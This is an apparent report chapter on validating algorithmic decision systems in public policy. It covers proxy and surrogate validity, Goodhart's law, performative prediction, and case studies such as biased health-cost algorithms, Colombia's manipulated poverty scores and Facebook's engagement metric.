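In *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that forecasters cannot safely use relationships observed under one policy to predict the effects of another. In simplified form, write y for what people do, x for their circumstances, λ for the policy, and θ for the way people respond to their circumstances. Then

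y = F(x, θ(λ)).

Forecasters estimate how people respond under the old policy and use that estimate to predict the effects of the new one. But people may respond differently once the policy changes.

Under the agency's old income limit, savings did not affect the benefit. Suppose a survey accurately shows that 8% of recipients have enough savings to fall below 60 points. Once savings reduce a person's points, some of these people will pay off debts or put money in a relative's name, so fewer than 8% will lose the benefit and a forecast based on the survey will be too high. Agent-based models have the same problem if their rules come from past behaviour, and language models may too, because people wrote the training text under earlier policies.

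Language models have learned from accounts of many past reforms, so they may be able to predict how people respond when rules change. In *Can Large Language Models Anticipate Behavioral Responses to Social Policies?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) hope to use this ability where conventional statistics are unreliable and pilots are expensive. Their model predicts whether flexible workers in China will enrol in a pension. But much of its improvement came from adding pension rules and statistical estimates of past behaviour to the prompt, so it partly relies on the relationships that Lucas warned about. This matters more for policies that give people a strong reason to change their habits, such as a new penalty for savings, than for a small rise in an existing income limit.

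### Simulating a whole society

*Conditional Endorsement* (2026) lists simulations of national economies and of a basic income in a society of more than 10,000 language-model agents. These are much harder to validate than a simulated survey. Hewitt and colleagues could check GPT-4's predictions against hundreds of measured effects, but a national reform happens only once, while many other things are changing. Errors can also build up as agents react to one another. *Simulating Public Administration Crisis* (2023) warns that agents may become more alike in long simulations, or may replay real events from their training data. A simulated country can help an agency think of possible consequences, but the evidence does not justify using it to forecast how many people will lose their homes.

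### Choosing what to test in the field

Many defenders of simulation claim only that it can help choose which options to test, and the evidence supports this more modest claim better. An agency might have 20 versions of a letter about the new score and enough money to test four. A language model could help choose the four, because this requires only a rough ranking. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) support this use in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*. Their simulated participants reproduced the direction of effects in three foreign-policy experiments, although simulated effects can be the wrong size. *SimGym* (2026) reports that simulated shoppers reliably predicted the outcomes of tests comparing two versions of an online shop. This is encouraging evidence about behaviour, but choosing between shop layouts is very different from deciding whether to claim a benefit.

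The agency should not use the simulated effect to decide how many people the field trial needs. That number is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so if the simulation exaggerated the effect by a factor of 4.9, the trial would need 24 times as many people as planned.

Simulations can also reveal faults before real people encounter them. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) examines simulated respondents' reasoning to see whether they interpret a survey question as its designers intended. If some simulated applicants count a pension as savings, the agency can reread the form and correct it, even if the simulation got the share of confused applicants wrong. Finding no faults is less reassuring, because Peng and colleagues' twins tended to know the right answers when real people did not. They might easily complete a form that confuses many claimants.

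Researchers can also combine simulated answers with a real trial. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* examines this approach. Suppose a model predicts that 80% of claimants will complete the new form, but only 68% of a random sample do. The agency can lower its estimate for everyone by 12 percentage points. This corrects the model's average error, but it reduces the number of participants needed only if the model's predictions help distinguish claimants who will complete the form from those who won't. If the predictions have a correlation of r with real results, the number of participants can fall by at most a fraction r². Peng and colleagues found a correlation of 0.20, which would allow a reduction of at most 4%. In the vaccination trials in Ghana and Sweden, simulated participants improved precision no more than a regression with four items did.

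## When can a proxy metric stand in for the real outcome?

Tests on past records, pilots, staged rollouts and simulations usually measure a proxy rather than the outcome itself. A proxy can safely stand in for the outcome only if its errors don't depend on who people are or what the system does to them. If a proxy misses more harm in one group than in another, a model that predicts the proxy perfectly will still be unfair. A system may also improve the proxy without improving the outcome, in which case even a well-run trial can show a benefit that doesn't exist.

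### What makes a measure valid

Suppose a benefits agency wants to know how much hardship its new software causes by wrongly stopping people's payments. No database records hardship, so the agency counts formal complaints. Social scientists call an idea such as hardship a construct, and a measure has construct validity to the extent that it captures the construct it is meant to capture. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that many of the harms blamed on biased algorithms come from a mismatch between a construct and the number that represents it. They describe seven checks, which the agency could apply to its complaints:

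| Check | Question | What the agency might find |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the figures look plausible? | One office stopped 2,000 payments and had no complaints |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover all of the construct and nothing else? | Some complaints are about rude staff |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with measures already known to be good? | Complaints rise where rent arrears rise |
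| Discriminant validity | Does it track something else instead? | Complaints depend more on fluency in English than on lost income |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related things that were not used to build it? | Offices with more complaints send more people to food banks |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support what is already known about the construct? | People without savings complain no more than others, though they must suffer more |
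| Consequential validity | What happens when people use the measure? | Managers judged on complaints make it harder to complain |

Jacobs and Wallach stress that validity is a matter of degree. A measure can also pass a check for the wrong reason. Two scores that predict reoffending will agree closely if both rely on arrests, but this agreement provides no information about crimes that did not lead to an arrest.

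A measure should also be reliable, meaning it gives the same result when nothing has changed. One model that rated teachers by their pupils' test results gave an experienced New York teacher 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Britain's Universal Credit system had a similar fault. If someone was paid a monthly wage of £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April, the system could count both payments in one month and cut the person's benefit as if they earned £2,000 a month. According to Jacobs and Wallach, the developers might have caught this by checking whether a claimant's measured income depended on the date of the claim.

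*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the same ideas to language models that grade the output of other models. It associates random errors with poor reliability and systematic errors with poor validity. As the agency collects more cases in a pilot, random errors tend to cancel out, but systematic errors remain.

In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) recommend agreeing on an explicit definition before anyone builds a test, because the people affected can argue about a definition much more easily than about code. To measure how often a chatbot demeans social groups, for example, researchers might count phrases that compare people to animals or diseases. Disabled people could then point out that this misses phrases that call them "inspirational". Wallach and colleagues found that two widely used tests of stereotyping lacked such a definition, so the people who labelled the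 examples had to rely on their own ideas of what a stereotype is.

### Health cost as a proxy for health need

A well-known case of a bad proxy comes from American hospitals. Many run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments, and use software to choose the patients. The industry estimates that such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used tool, using its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, along with their insurance claims, diagnoses and laboratory results. The hospital automatically put forward patients in the top 3% of scores for the programme, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

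The tool did not use race. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, on the assumption that patients who need the most care cost the most. Its predictions were about equally good for Black and white patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. An auditor who checked only the tool's cost predictions would have found almost no racial bias.

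The researchers then found that, at the cut-off for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia at the same scores. Because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, a model that predicted spending accurately had to understate their needs. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and doctors' prejudice.

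To estimate how many places this affected, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new models on the same data, changing only what each model predicted:

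| What the model predicted | Black patients in its top 3% | Share of all costs in its top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in its top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

A hospital could have defended any of these targets, and each model was reasonably good at finding patients who scored highly on the other two. Yet the choice of target could nearly double the share of Black patients in the top group. The share stayed below the simulation's 46.5%, probably because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, whereas a model has to predict them. Doctors' judgement corrected little of the bias, since 19.2% of enrolled patients were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among patients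 with similar scores.

The tool's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost. Using this target with the same inputs and training method cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

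Researchers have since turned the lesson into general advice, but spending is still a common proxy. Chicago Booth's *Holding algorithmic bias at bay* describes an initiative that has helped health systems look for the same mistake in their own tools since November 2019. Its *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021) advises organisations to write down what an ideal algorithm would predict before they look at the data they have. Yet Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers cover older Americans at public expense, still bases its payments on past spending, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2025). The article describes a study of 4.3 million patients that tested ways to correct payments for groups on which the system has historically spent less.

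The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because a condition is counted only if a doctor has diagnosed it. If Black patients were underdiagnosed, the true gap in illness was larger than one condition. The sickest patients are also not always the ones who gain most from extra care, just as the student most likely to drop out may not gain most from tutoring. Obermeyer and colleagues show convincingly that cost is a poor proxy for illness, but their data are weaker evidence of which patients the programme would have helped most.

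### Arrest as a proxy for crime

Courts want to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but they only have records of arrests and convictions. COMPAS, an American risk score, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. This counts people whom police arrest by mistake and leaves out people who commit crimes without being caught. The error also depends on where people live. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) cites research from Seattle, where police concentrated on certain areas and so arrested a larger share of the Black people who delivered drugs than of the white people who did.

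With such a proxy, giving a model more information can make it worse. Suppose two people were each arrested twice last year for selling drugs. One lives in a heavily policed area, where 20% of sales lead to an arrest, and the other in an area where 10% do. The same record takes fewer sales to build up in the first area. If sellers in both areas make 10 sales a year on average but vary widely, reasonable estimates are:

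| | Heavily policed area | Lightly policed area |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests last year | 2 | 2 |
| Estimated sales a year | 10 | 15 |
| Expected arrests next year | 2.0 | 1.5 |

A model that uses neighbourhood as an input will correctly predict more arrests for the first person. A court that reads this as a prediction of crime will treat that person as the greater risk, even though they sell less often. A model without that input would give both people the same score, which is still wrong but a smaller error.

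Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose a developer is considering adding one more fact about a person to a model. If, among people who are otherwise alike, that fact is positively correlated with the proxy but negatively correlated with the true outcome, or the reverse, leaving it out improves predictions of the true outcome. The simplest version of the proof assumes that the fact has a linear effect on the prediction. If the proxy differs from the outcome only by random noise, more information generally helps.

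Nobody can check the second correlation from arrest records. When Zanger-Tishler and colleagues applied their method to 25,918 people arrested for serious offences in a large American county, they had to simulate the crimes that people went on to commit. Whether the model should include neighbourhood depended on how strongly they assumed it was related to crime. A court therefore needs a theory of how arrests come about, which a high AUC for predicting arrests doesn't provide. Arrests are probably a better proxy for offences that victims usually report than for drug sales, which police mostly find in the places where they look for them.

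Diagnoses can also be a misleading proxy for disease. In *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024), models trained on diabetes diagnoses underestimated the true risk, and adding health insurance status as an input made their predictions worse. Uninsured people get fewer diagnoses, so the models associated being uninsured with better health. A model that explicitly accounted for poor access to care predicted the disease better.

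### Foster care as a proxy for harm

Grimon and Mills explain that the developers of Colorado's child-protection score designed it to predict entry into foster care because removal from home is one of the more reliable signs of serious concern in an agency's records, although staff have some discretion over removals.

That discretion is the main problem, because the target is a decision made by the same agency that uses the score. If staff remove poor children from their families more readily than richer children in equal danger, the model will learn to give poor children higher scores for the same level of danger. The records also leave out harm that the agency never discovered. Grimon and Mills calculate that most children in California with a first confirmed case of maltreatment had been the subject of an earlier report that the agency did not investigate.

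Using the score can make the proxy even less trustworthy. If a high score makes staff more willing to remove a child, more high-scoring children will enter foster care, and the score will look more accurate than it is. The Colorado trial used hospital records as an independent check, but these miss children whose parents avoid doctors. The records do seem to include serious cases, since more than half of the children whose maltreatment a hospital confirmed were in the worst 1% on the trial's index of harm.

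### Early results that mislead about later ones

Some outcomes take years to appear, so researchers predict a treatment's effect on them from an early measurement, called a surrogate. A surrogate has to meet a stricter standard than a proxy used to describe people, because it must respond to the treatment the same way the outcome does.

The statistician Ross Prentice gave the classic condition in 1989. Write T for the treatment, S for the surrogate and Y for the later outcome. Then S is a valid surrogate if it is related to Y and

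P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S).

In words, once we know a person's surrogate value, also knowing whether they had the treatment doesn't improve our prediction of their outcome. Any effect the treatment has on the outcome has to show up in the surrogate.

A strong correlation between surrogate and outcome does not guarantee this. Suppose each unit of the surrogate adds 1 to the outcome, and a treatment raises the surrogate by 1 but also directly lowers the outcome by 1.5. Then Y = S − 1.5T, and for a typical person:

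| | Surrogate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Without the treatment | 5 | 5.0 |
| With the treatment | 6 | 4.5 |

The treatment improves the surrogate but makes the person worse off by 0.5, a result statisticians call the surrogate paradox. Past records would not reveal this harm, because among untreated people the surrogate and the outcome rise together perfectly. Prentice's condition fails because someone with a surrogate value of 6 has an outcome of 6 without the treatment and 4.5 with it. In a benefits agency, the surrogate could be how quickly claimants get a decision. Faster decisions help people, but software that speeds them up by refusing unclear claims could do more harm than good.

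A proxy can improve while the real outcome gets worse, as happened with a group of heart drugs. People who have extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, and in the 1980s doctors widely prescribed drugs that suppress those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs saved lives by randomly assigning 1,498 patients to one of two drugs, encainide or flecainide, or to a placebo. All of them had already responded well to a drug, so the proxy, the number of extra beats, had improved for everyone in the trial. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo (3.5%). The drugs suppressed the extra beats but could also cause fatal rhythm disturbances.

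Doctors had a plausible theory and a real correlation, and only a trial that counted deaths showed that they were wrong. Testing Prentice's condition always requires measuring the later outcome, and a surrogate that works for one treatment may fail for the next. An agency that has found quick decisions to be a good surrogate when it hires more staff can't assume the same when it buys software.

### Combining several early measures

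A single surrogate can easily miss one of the ways in which a treatment works. Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang (2019) therefore proposed a surrogate index, which combines several early measures into one prediction. Researchers first use older data to estimate the later outcome that usually follows each combination of early measures:

h(S₁, …, Sₖ) = E[Y | S₁, …, Sₖ].

They then calculate this prediction for everyone in a new trial and compare the averages of the two groups.

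Suppose a benefits agency wants to know whether its software affects people's chances of having a settled home five years later. After six months, it knows who has a job, who is behind with the rent and who has had to claim again. Older records might show that 90% of people with a job and no arrears had a settled home after five years, but only 55% of people with arrears and no job. The agency can use these records to predict each current claimant's chance of having a settled home. If the average prediction is 78% for claimants whose cases went through the software and 75% for the others, the estimated long-term effect is a gain of 3 percentage points.

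This works under three assumptions. The two groups must be comparable, which random assignment ensures. The early measures together must satisfy Prentice's condition. They must also predict the later outcome in the new trial as they did in the older data, the kind of stability that Lucas warned forecasters not to take for granted. If the software also harms people in a way that none of the early measures captures, and the harm exceeds 3 points, the true effect is negative.

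Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training experiment in California that had followed participants for nine years. Using employment in the first year and a half, they could have estimated the effect on average employment over all nine years with a standard error 35% smaller than the direct estimate's. But early employment is an unusually natural predictor of later employment. Even then, a programme that sends people to college may lower employment at first and raise it later. In the same experiment, one county's programme pushed people to find jobs quickly and had the largest early effects, but its lead over counties that put more weight on education shrank over time.

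### Self-reported time savings

Governments that try out AI assistants often ask staff how much time they have saved. From September to December 2024, the UK's Government Digital Service gave 20,000 civil servants access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook. Users said they saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 13 working days a year, according to the service's 2025 report.

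The figure uses staff's own estimates as a proxy for the time they saved, and time saved as a proxy for the benefit to the public. No comparison group did the same work without the assistant, and staff who like a tool may overestimate how much it helps them. The Department for Work and Pensions made a somewhat better comparison in its own trial by surveying staff with and without Copilot. It put the saving at 19 minutes a day, but also relied on people's own estimates.

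In a Department for Business and Trade trial with 1,000 licences in late 2024, evaluators not only asked staff for estimates but also watched some of them do set tasks. People with Copilot wrote summaries faster and better. They produced slides about seven minutes faster but to a lower standard, and they analysed spreadsheets more slowly and less well. The evaluators observed only a small number of people, so these results are only suggestive. They found no robust evidence that the time savings had made staff more productive. This doesn't contradict the 26-minute figure, because someone can save time on an email and spend it on work that adds little, or on correcting a bad slide.

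People can be wrong about whether AI saved them time. In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers working on software projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each of 246 tasks to either allow or forbid AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

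That slowdown applied to early-2025 tools and is out of date. METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and described the results in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR considered these figures unreliable and thought they probably understated the speedup. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI, so the trial lost many of the tasks on which AI helped most. Some programmers also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure the time spent on each task. METR thought AI was probably speeding programmers up more in early 2026 than it had a year before.

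The finding about self-reports has held up better than the one about speed. Although the programmers had just done the work, their estimates were about 40 percentage points away from the measured result. A department can get more reliable evidence at moderate cost by randomly deciding who gets the assistant first and then using its own records to count finished cases, corrections and appeals. The study of customer-support agents used a similar measure, problems resolved per hour. Evaluations of AI agents have the same weakness as self-reports. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites evidence that these evaluations systematically fail to support the productivity claims people base on them.

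### Checking a proxy before relying on it

An agency that can't measure the outcome for everyone can still find out how far off its proxy is, for example by using several proxies with different weaknesses. Complaints understate hardship among people who speak little English, but records of rent arrears don't depend on anyone complaining. If both increase after a system launches, hardship has probably increased. Five measures that all depend on complaints would provide much less evidence.

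A more direct check is to measure the true outcome in a small sample. Suppose the agency's software has stopped 10,000 payments and 400 people have complained. Experienced staff recheck a random 200 of the cases with a complaint and 400 of those without:

| | Cases | Rechecked | Found to be wrong | Estimated wrong in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 400 | 200 | 120 (60%) | 240 |
| No complaint | 9,600 | 400 | 20 (5%) | 480 |

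The software wrongly stopped an estimated 720 payments, and complaints revealed only a third of them. The estimate of wrongly stopped payments among people who did not complain is uncertain (roughly 275 to 685), so any extra rechecks should go to that group. The agency can also repeat the exercise for different groups to see whether some are less likely to complain when they wrongly lose money.

Agencies that recheck only the cases a proxy has flagged can wrongly conclude that it is safe to use, because they never see the cases it missed. In *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), a language model labelled job advertisements as remote or not remote. A statistical analysis using those labels gave 0.086 when it should have given 0.150. Correcting the adverts wrongly labelled as remote did not help (0.077), but correcting the remote adverts the model had missed brought the result to 0.153.

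The sample can be small if the agency only has to choose between proxies. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* returns to the health-cost case and reports that data on 1,024 patients, 3% of those available, were enough to identify the least biased target.

If the agency can't check even a small sample, it can work out how wrong the proxy would have to be to reverse its conclusion, which statisticians call a sensitivity analysis. Suppose a software update cuts the number of justified complaints from 240 to 180, while the number of stopped payments stays the same. If a third of the people affected complained both before and after the update, wrongly stopped payments fell from 720 to 540. But if the share who complain dropped to a quarter, the number is still 720, and if the share dropped further, the number rose. The agency then has to judge whether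 the update could have put that many people off complaining. It might have if the new letters say that a computer has checked the decision, or if the complaint form has moved online.

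## What happens when people or AI systems optimise the metric?

A proxy that tracks its outcome well in old records can stop tracking it once somebody gains from a better score. Claimants, officials, suppliers and AI systems can all raise a score without improving the outcome it is meant to measure. Researchers have measured damage ranging from a modest loss of accuracy to hundreds of thousands of suspicious entries in a national register of the poor.

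### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, stated his law at a conference in Sydney in 1975. Central banks had found steady statistical relationships between the money supply and the rest of the economy, and had tried to steer the economy with them. As Goodhart (1984) put it in *Problems of Monetary Management*, an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart later recalled, in comments a blog reposted as *goodharts law* (2018), that the relationships seemed to break down most where banks had chosen them as targets. He had meant the law as a humorous, throwaway line. The popular version, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

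The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion about social statistics in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976). He wrote that the more people use an indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and that it will also tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". This second claim goes beyond Goodhart's. If a ministry judges schools by a maths test, the scores may become less informative, and pupils may also learn less history because teachers have dropped it.

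### Four ways a metric can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms, which call for different remedies.

The first, regressional Goodhart, needs no bad behaviour at all. Suppose a government department tests many decision systems and buys the one with the best score. Each score M is the system's true value G plus random noise ε. If G and ε are independent and normally distributed, and we measure both from their averages, then the expected value of a system that scores m is

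E[G | M = m] = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ε)).

If the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half. A system that scores 2 above average therefore has an expected value of only 1 above average, and the rest of its score is luck. The top scorer is still the best choice if every test was equally noisy. But if another system scored 1.5 above average in a larger pilot with a quarter of the noise variance, its expected value is 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 above average, so the department should buy that system instead.

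*Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that this seems the easiest mechanism to counter, because Bayes' rule gives the correction. But the buyer has to know how the noise is distributed, and the correction changes completely if very large errors are more common than a normal distribution implies. Suppose true values and ordinary noise both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but in 1 test out of 100 the supplier has trained its system on the test cases, which adds 10 points. If a system scores 4, it was almost certainly not trained on the test cases, and its expected value is 2 above average. A system that scores 8 almost certainly was. It would have scored −2 without that training, so its expected value is 1 below average. A department that picks this system because it has the highest score should expect a worse system than if it had picked at random.

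El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome of optimising a metric depends on the tails of the error distribution, which contain the extreme errors. They call the law "weak" when optimising the metric further does not help the goal, and "strong" when it harms the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that the metric's error is independent of the true value, which matters in practice because a supplier with a poor product has more reason to cheat.

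Extremal Goodhart occurs when a relationship holds in the usual range but not beyond it. Suppose a recruitment firm finds that, among people who send 5 to 20 job applications a week, those who send more are keener and stay longer in the job. If its software favours the highest counts, it will select people whose AI agents send 500 a week. The firm can guard against this by not extrapolating beyond the range it has studied.

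In causal Goodhart, an organisation changes a metric that is correlated with the outcome but does not cause it. For example, a benefits agency might notice that claims with many supporting documents contain fewer overpayments. This could happen because organised people both keep documents and report their earnings accurately. Requiring ten documents from everyone would then raise the number of documents without making anyone more organised. The agency could discover the mistake by testing the requirement in an experiment, but collecting more data of the same kind would only show the same correlation.

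Adversarial Goodhart involves people whose goals differ from those of whoever set the metric. Wells Fargo, an American bank, pressed its staff to sell more products to each customer, and staff opened accounts that customers had not asked for. In 2017 the bank estimated that up to 3.5 million accounts might have been unauthorised.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the "adversarial" category is too broad to be very useful and that the regressional kind doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection is fair. In the purchasing example with normal noise, the score is exactly as informative after the department starts using it as before, and only a naive reading of it is wrong. In the Wells Fargo case, by contrast, the number of accounts became a worse guide to what customers wanted.

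### When a rule changes the data it learns from

People who know how a score works can change what goes into it. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, describe this as a trade-off. Suppose a rule pays β for each unit of some behaviour, and changing the behaviour by a units costs a person ½ca². The person gains most by choosing

a = β / c.

Scores become less accurate because c differs from person to person. If it were the same for everyone, all scores would rise by the same amount and the agency could subtract it, although people would still have wasted their effort. Suppose a lender rewards phone calls, with β = 2. A customer with time to spare (c = 0.5) makes four extra calls a week, while one with two jobs (c = 2) makes one, so the score now partly measures free time.

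The lender's next model will learn from these altered calls. *Performative Prediction* (2020) set out a general theory of such loops, in which a model influences the data that people later use to judge and retrain it. Write D(θ) for the data that arise when model θ is in use, and ℓ(z; θ) for the model's error on case z. A model θ* is a stable point if

θ* minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)] over all θ, where z comes from D(θ*).

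No other model would do better on the data that θ* produces, so retraining changes nothing. An optimal model, by contrast, has the lowest error when we evaluate each candidate on the data it produces.

A stable model can be far from optimal. Suppose a lender charges more interest where it expects more defaults, and the extra cost pushes some borrowers into default. If it predicts a default rate of p for a neighbourhood, the actual rate is 5% + 0.8p. A lender that starts by predicting 10% sees 13% of borrowers default. It retrains, predicts 13% and sees 15.4%. Eventually it predicts 25%, and 25% default. Anyone who audits the model at that point will find its predictions exactly right, although only 5% would have defaulted if the lender had set interest rates as though there were no risk. Predicting zero would also have given a lower average squared error (0.05 compared with 0.19), because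 95% of borrowers would then have repaid.

The predictions settle in this example because each extra point of predicted risk causes less than one extra point of default. If each point caused 1.1 points of default, the predictions would keep climbing. The 2020 paper proved that retraining converges under a similar condition, which limits how strongly the data respond to the model. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, removed the condition for a broad class of common learning methods, provided that the organisation can choose at random among several models. These results make runaway loops less of a concern, but they don't guarantee that retraining ends with a good model. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a model can look perfectly calibrated on the data it produces and still have the largest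 error of any available model.

Raji and colleagues add that this theory describes how predictions shape outcomes without specifying the decisions in between. A regulator who learned that the lender's model was stable at 25% would still need to find out that interest rates were the cause.

### Colombia's poverty score

In the 1990s Colombia began to score families from 0 (poorest) to 100, using answers about their housing, utilities, education and household. Municipal officials arranged door-to-door interviews to collect the answers. Urban families with 47 points or fewer could get subsidised health insurance. The central government supplied the questionnaire and the computer program that calculated the scores, and regarded both as safeguards.

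In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2010) examined records from 1994 to 2003 on about 18 million people. At first, many Colombians thought that an interview alone would qualify them, and the number of interviews jumped before mayoral elections. Some time after July 1997, the government explained the scoring formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, scores clustered just below 47, with far fewer just above it.

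When the researchers recalculated the scores from the recorded answers, most of them matched, so someone had usually changed the answers rather than the final score. In one municipality, about 45,000 people interviewed on a single day all had a score of 31, with the same answers about schooling, earnings and possessions. Nationally, about 415,000 people had suspiciously similar answers, and 97% of them fell below the cut-off. In a national survey that nobody had a reason to manipulate, about 50% of people fell below it. If the 415,000 had resembled the people in that survey, roughly 195,000 fewer would have qualified.

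The researchers checked other explanations. Household surveys from the same period showed no jump at 47, and the mix of rich and poor neighbourhoods that officials visited had stayed about the same. The jump was larger where mayoral elections were closer, and it appeared to be smaller where more people read newspapers or belonged to community organisations. The evidence of manipulation is therefore very strong, though the records can't show who ordered each change. Some families also reportedly hid their possessions or borrowed children for the interview. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites an estimate that the manipulation amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

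The bunching also rules out a comparison around the cut-off like the one researchers used for Wisconsin's dropout warnings. In Colombia after 1997, many families were just below the cut-off because somebody had lowered their scores, so comparing families just below it with those just above would be misleading.

### An experiment on gaming in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues wanted to know whether a rule could account for gaming in advance. They built a smartphone app that resembled Kenya's popular lending apps, which base loan decisions partly on how people use their phones. The 1,557 participants agreed to let the app record data on their behaviour, such as the number of calls and texts.

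In the first stage, the app measured how hard each behaviour was to fake by offering random rewards for changing one behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. Participants could change the texts they sent more easily than the calls they received, and simple counts more easily than complex patterns. Gaming was twice as easy for people at the 90th percentile of gaming ability as for those at the 10th.

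In the second stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they had some trait, such as a high income. Some faced a standard rule fitted to past behaviour. Others faced a robust rule, which gave less weight to behaviours that were easy to fake. The researchers told some participants the exact formula and others only the target. They then measured how far the payments were from what each person's actual traits would have earned:

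| Rule | Error on past behaviour | Error in use, formula secret | Error in use, formula disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.66 | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust | $3.74 | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard formula increased its error by 23%. An organisation that disclosed its formula but switched to the robust rule would have lost only 9.3%. A developer who compared the two rules on past records would have chosen the standard one, even though it did worse in use.

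The experiment is good evidence that designers can forecast gaming, but it tested an easy case. The rules used at most three behaviours, and phone use was only weakly related to income. The robust rule's advantage is clear across all the traits together (p = 0.021), but for income alone it could have been chance (p = 0.495). Participants also had only a week to respond to each rule, while professional fraudsters have longer. Björkegren and colleagues cite a press report of a man who used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's secret formula, took $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

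The usual alternative is to retrain the model whenever people learn to game it. In a simulation in the 2020 version of the study, retraining took more than a thousand rounds to come close to the robust rule, and the early rounds produced very poor decisions. When the model learned from only the latest round, it alternated between two bad rules.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its news feed would favour posts that started conversations between people, and said this would be better for people's well-being. It measured "meaningful social interactions" with a points system. According to internal documents that *The Wall Street Journal* reported on in September 2021, a like was worth 1 point, a plain reshare 5 and a substantial comment 30.

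Angry arguments also produce comments and reshares. Facebook's own researchers warned that publishers and political parties were shifting towards outrage because it spread further. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had increased the share of its posts that were negative from 50% to 80%. The documents also show that staff proposed fixes, and that Mark Zuckerberg was reluctant to extend one of them if it would noticeably reduce the number of interactions.

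The company replied that any system of this kind will be exploited in some ways, and that it had a team to find and limit the harm. A spokesman said that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Nick Clegg, then a Facebook vice-president, accused the newspaper of selective quotation.

The documents are good evidence that the metric rewarded some content the company did not want and that people who posted for a living noticed, although a party's estimate of its own posts is not a controlled measurement. They don't show that the change divided society, which is the broader claim Facebook denied. In an experiment during the 2020 American election, researchers working with the company gave randomly chosen users a chronological feed instead of the ranked one. After three months, the users' political attitudes had not measurably changed. But the experiment could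 not test whether the ranked feed changed how parties behaved, because parties kept writing for the millions of people who still had it.

### How builders and buyers game an evaluation

A company that sells a decision system usually knows more about it than the buyer does, and can often choose the metric by which others judge it. Epic's sepsis model looked far better at Tufts Medicine when it was judged once per hospital stay than when it was judged hour by hour, so a seller could truthfully quote the first figure and still mislead a ward that has to respond every hour. A department that wants to defend its purchase can likewise count the debts its software raised and leave out how many were cancelled on appeal.

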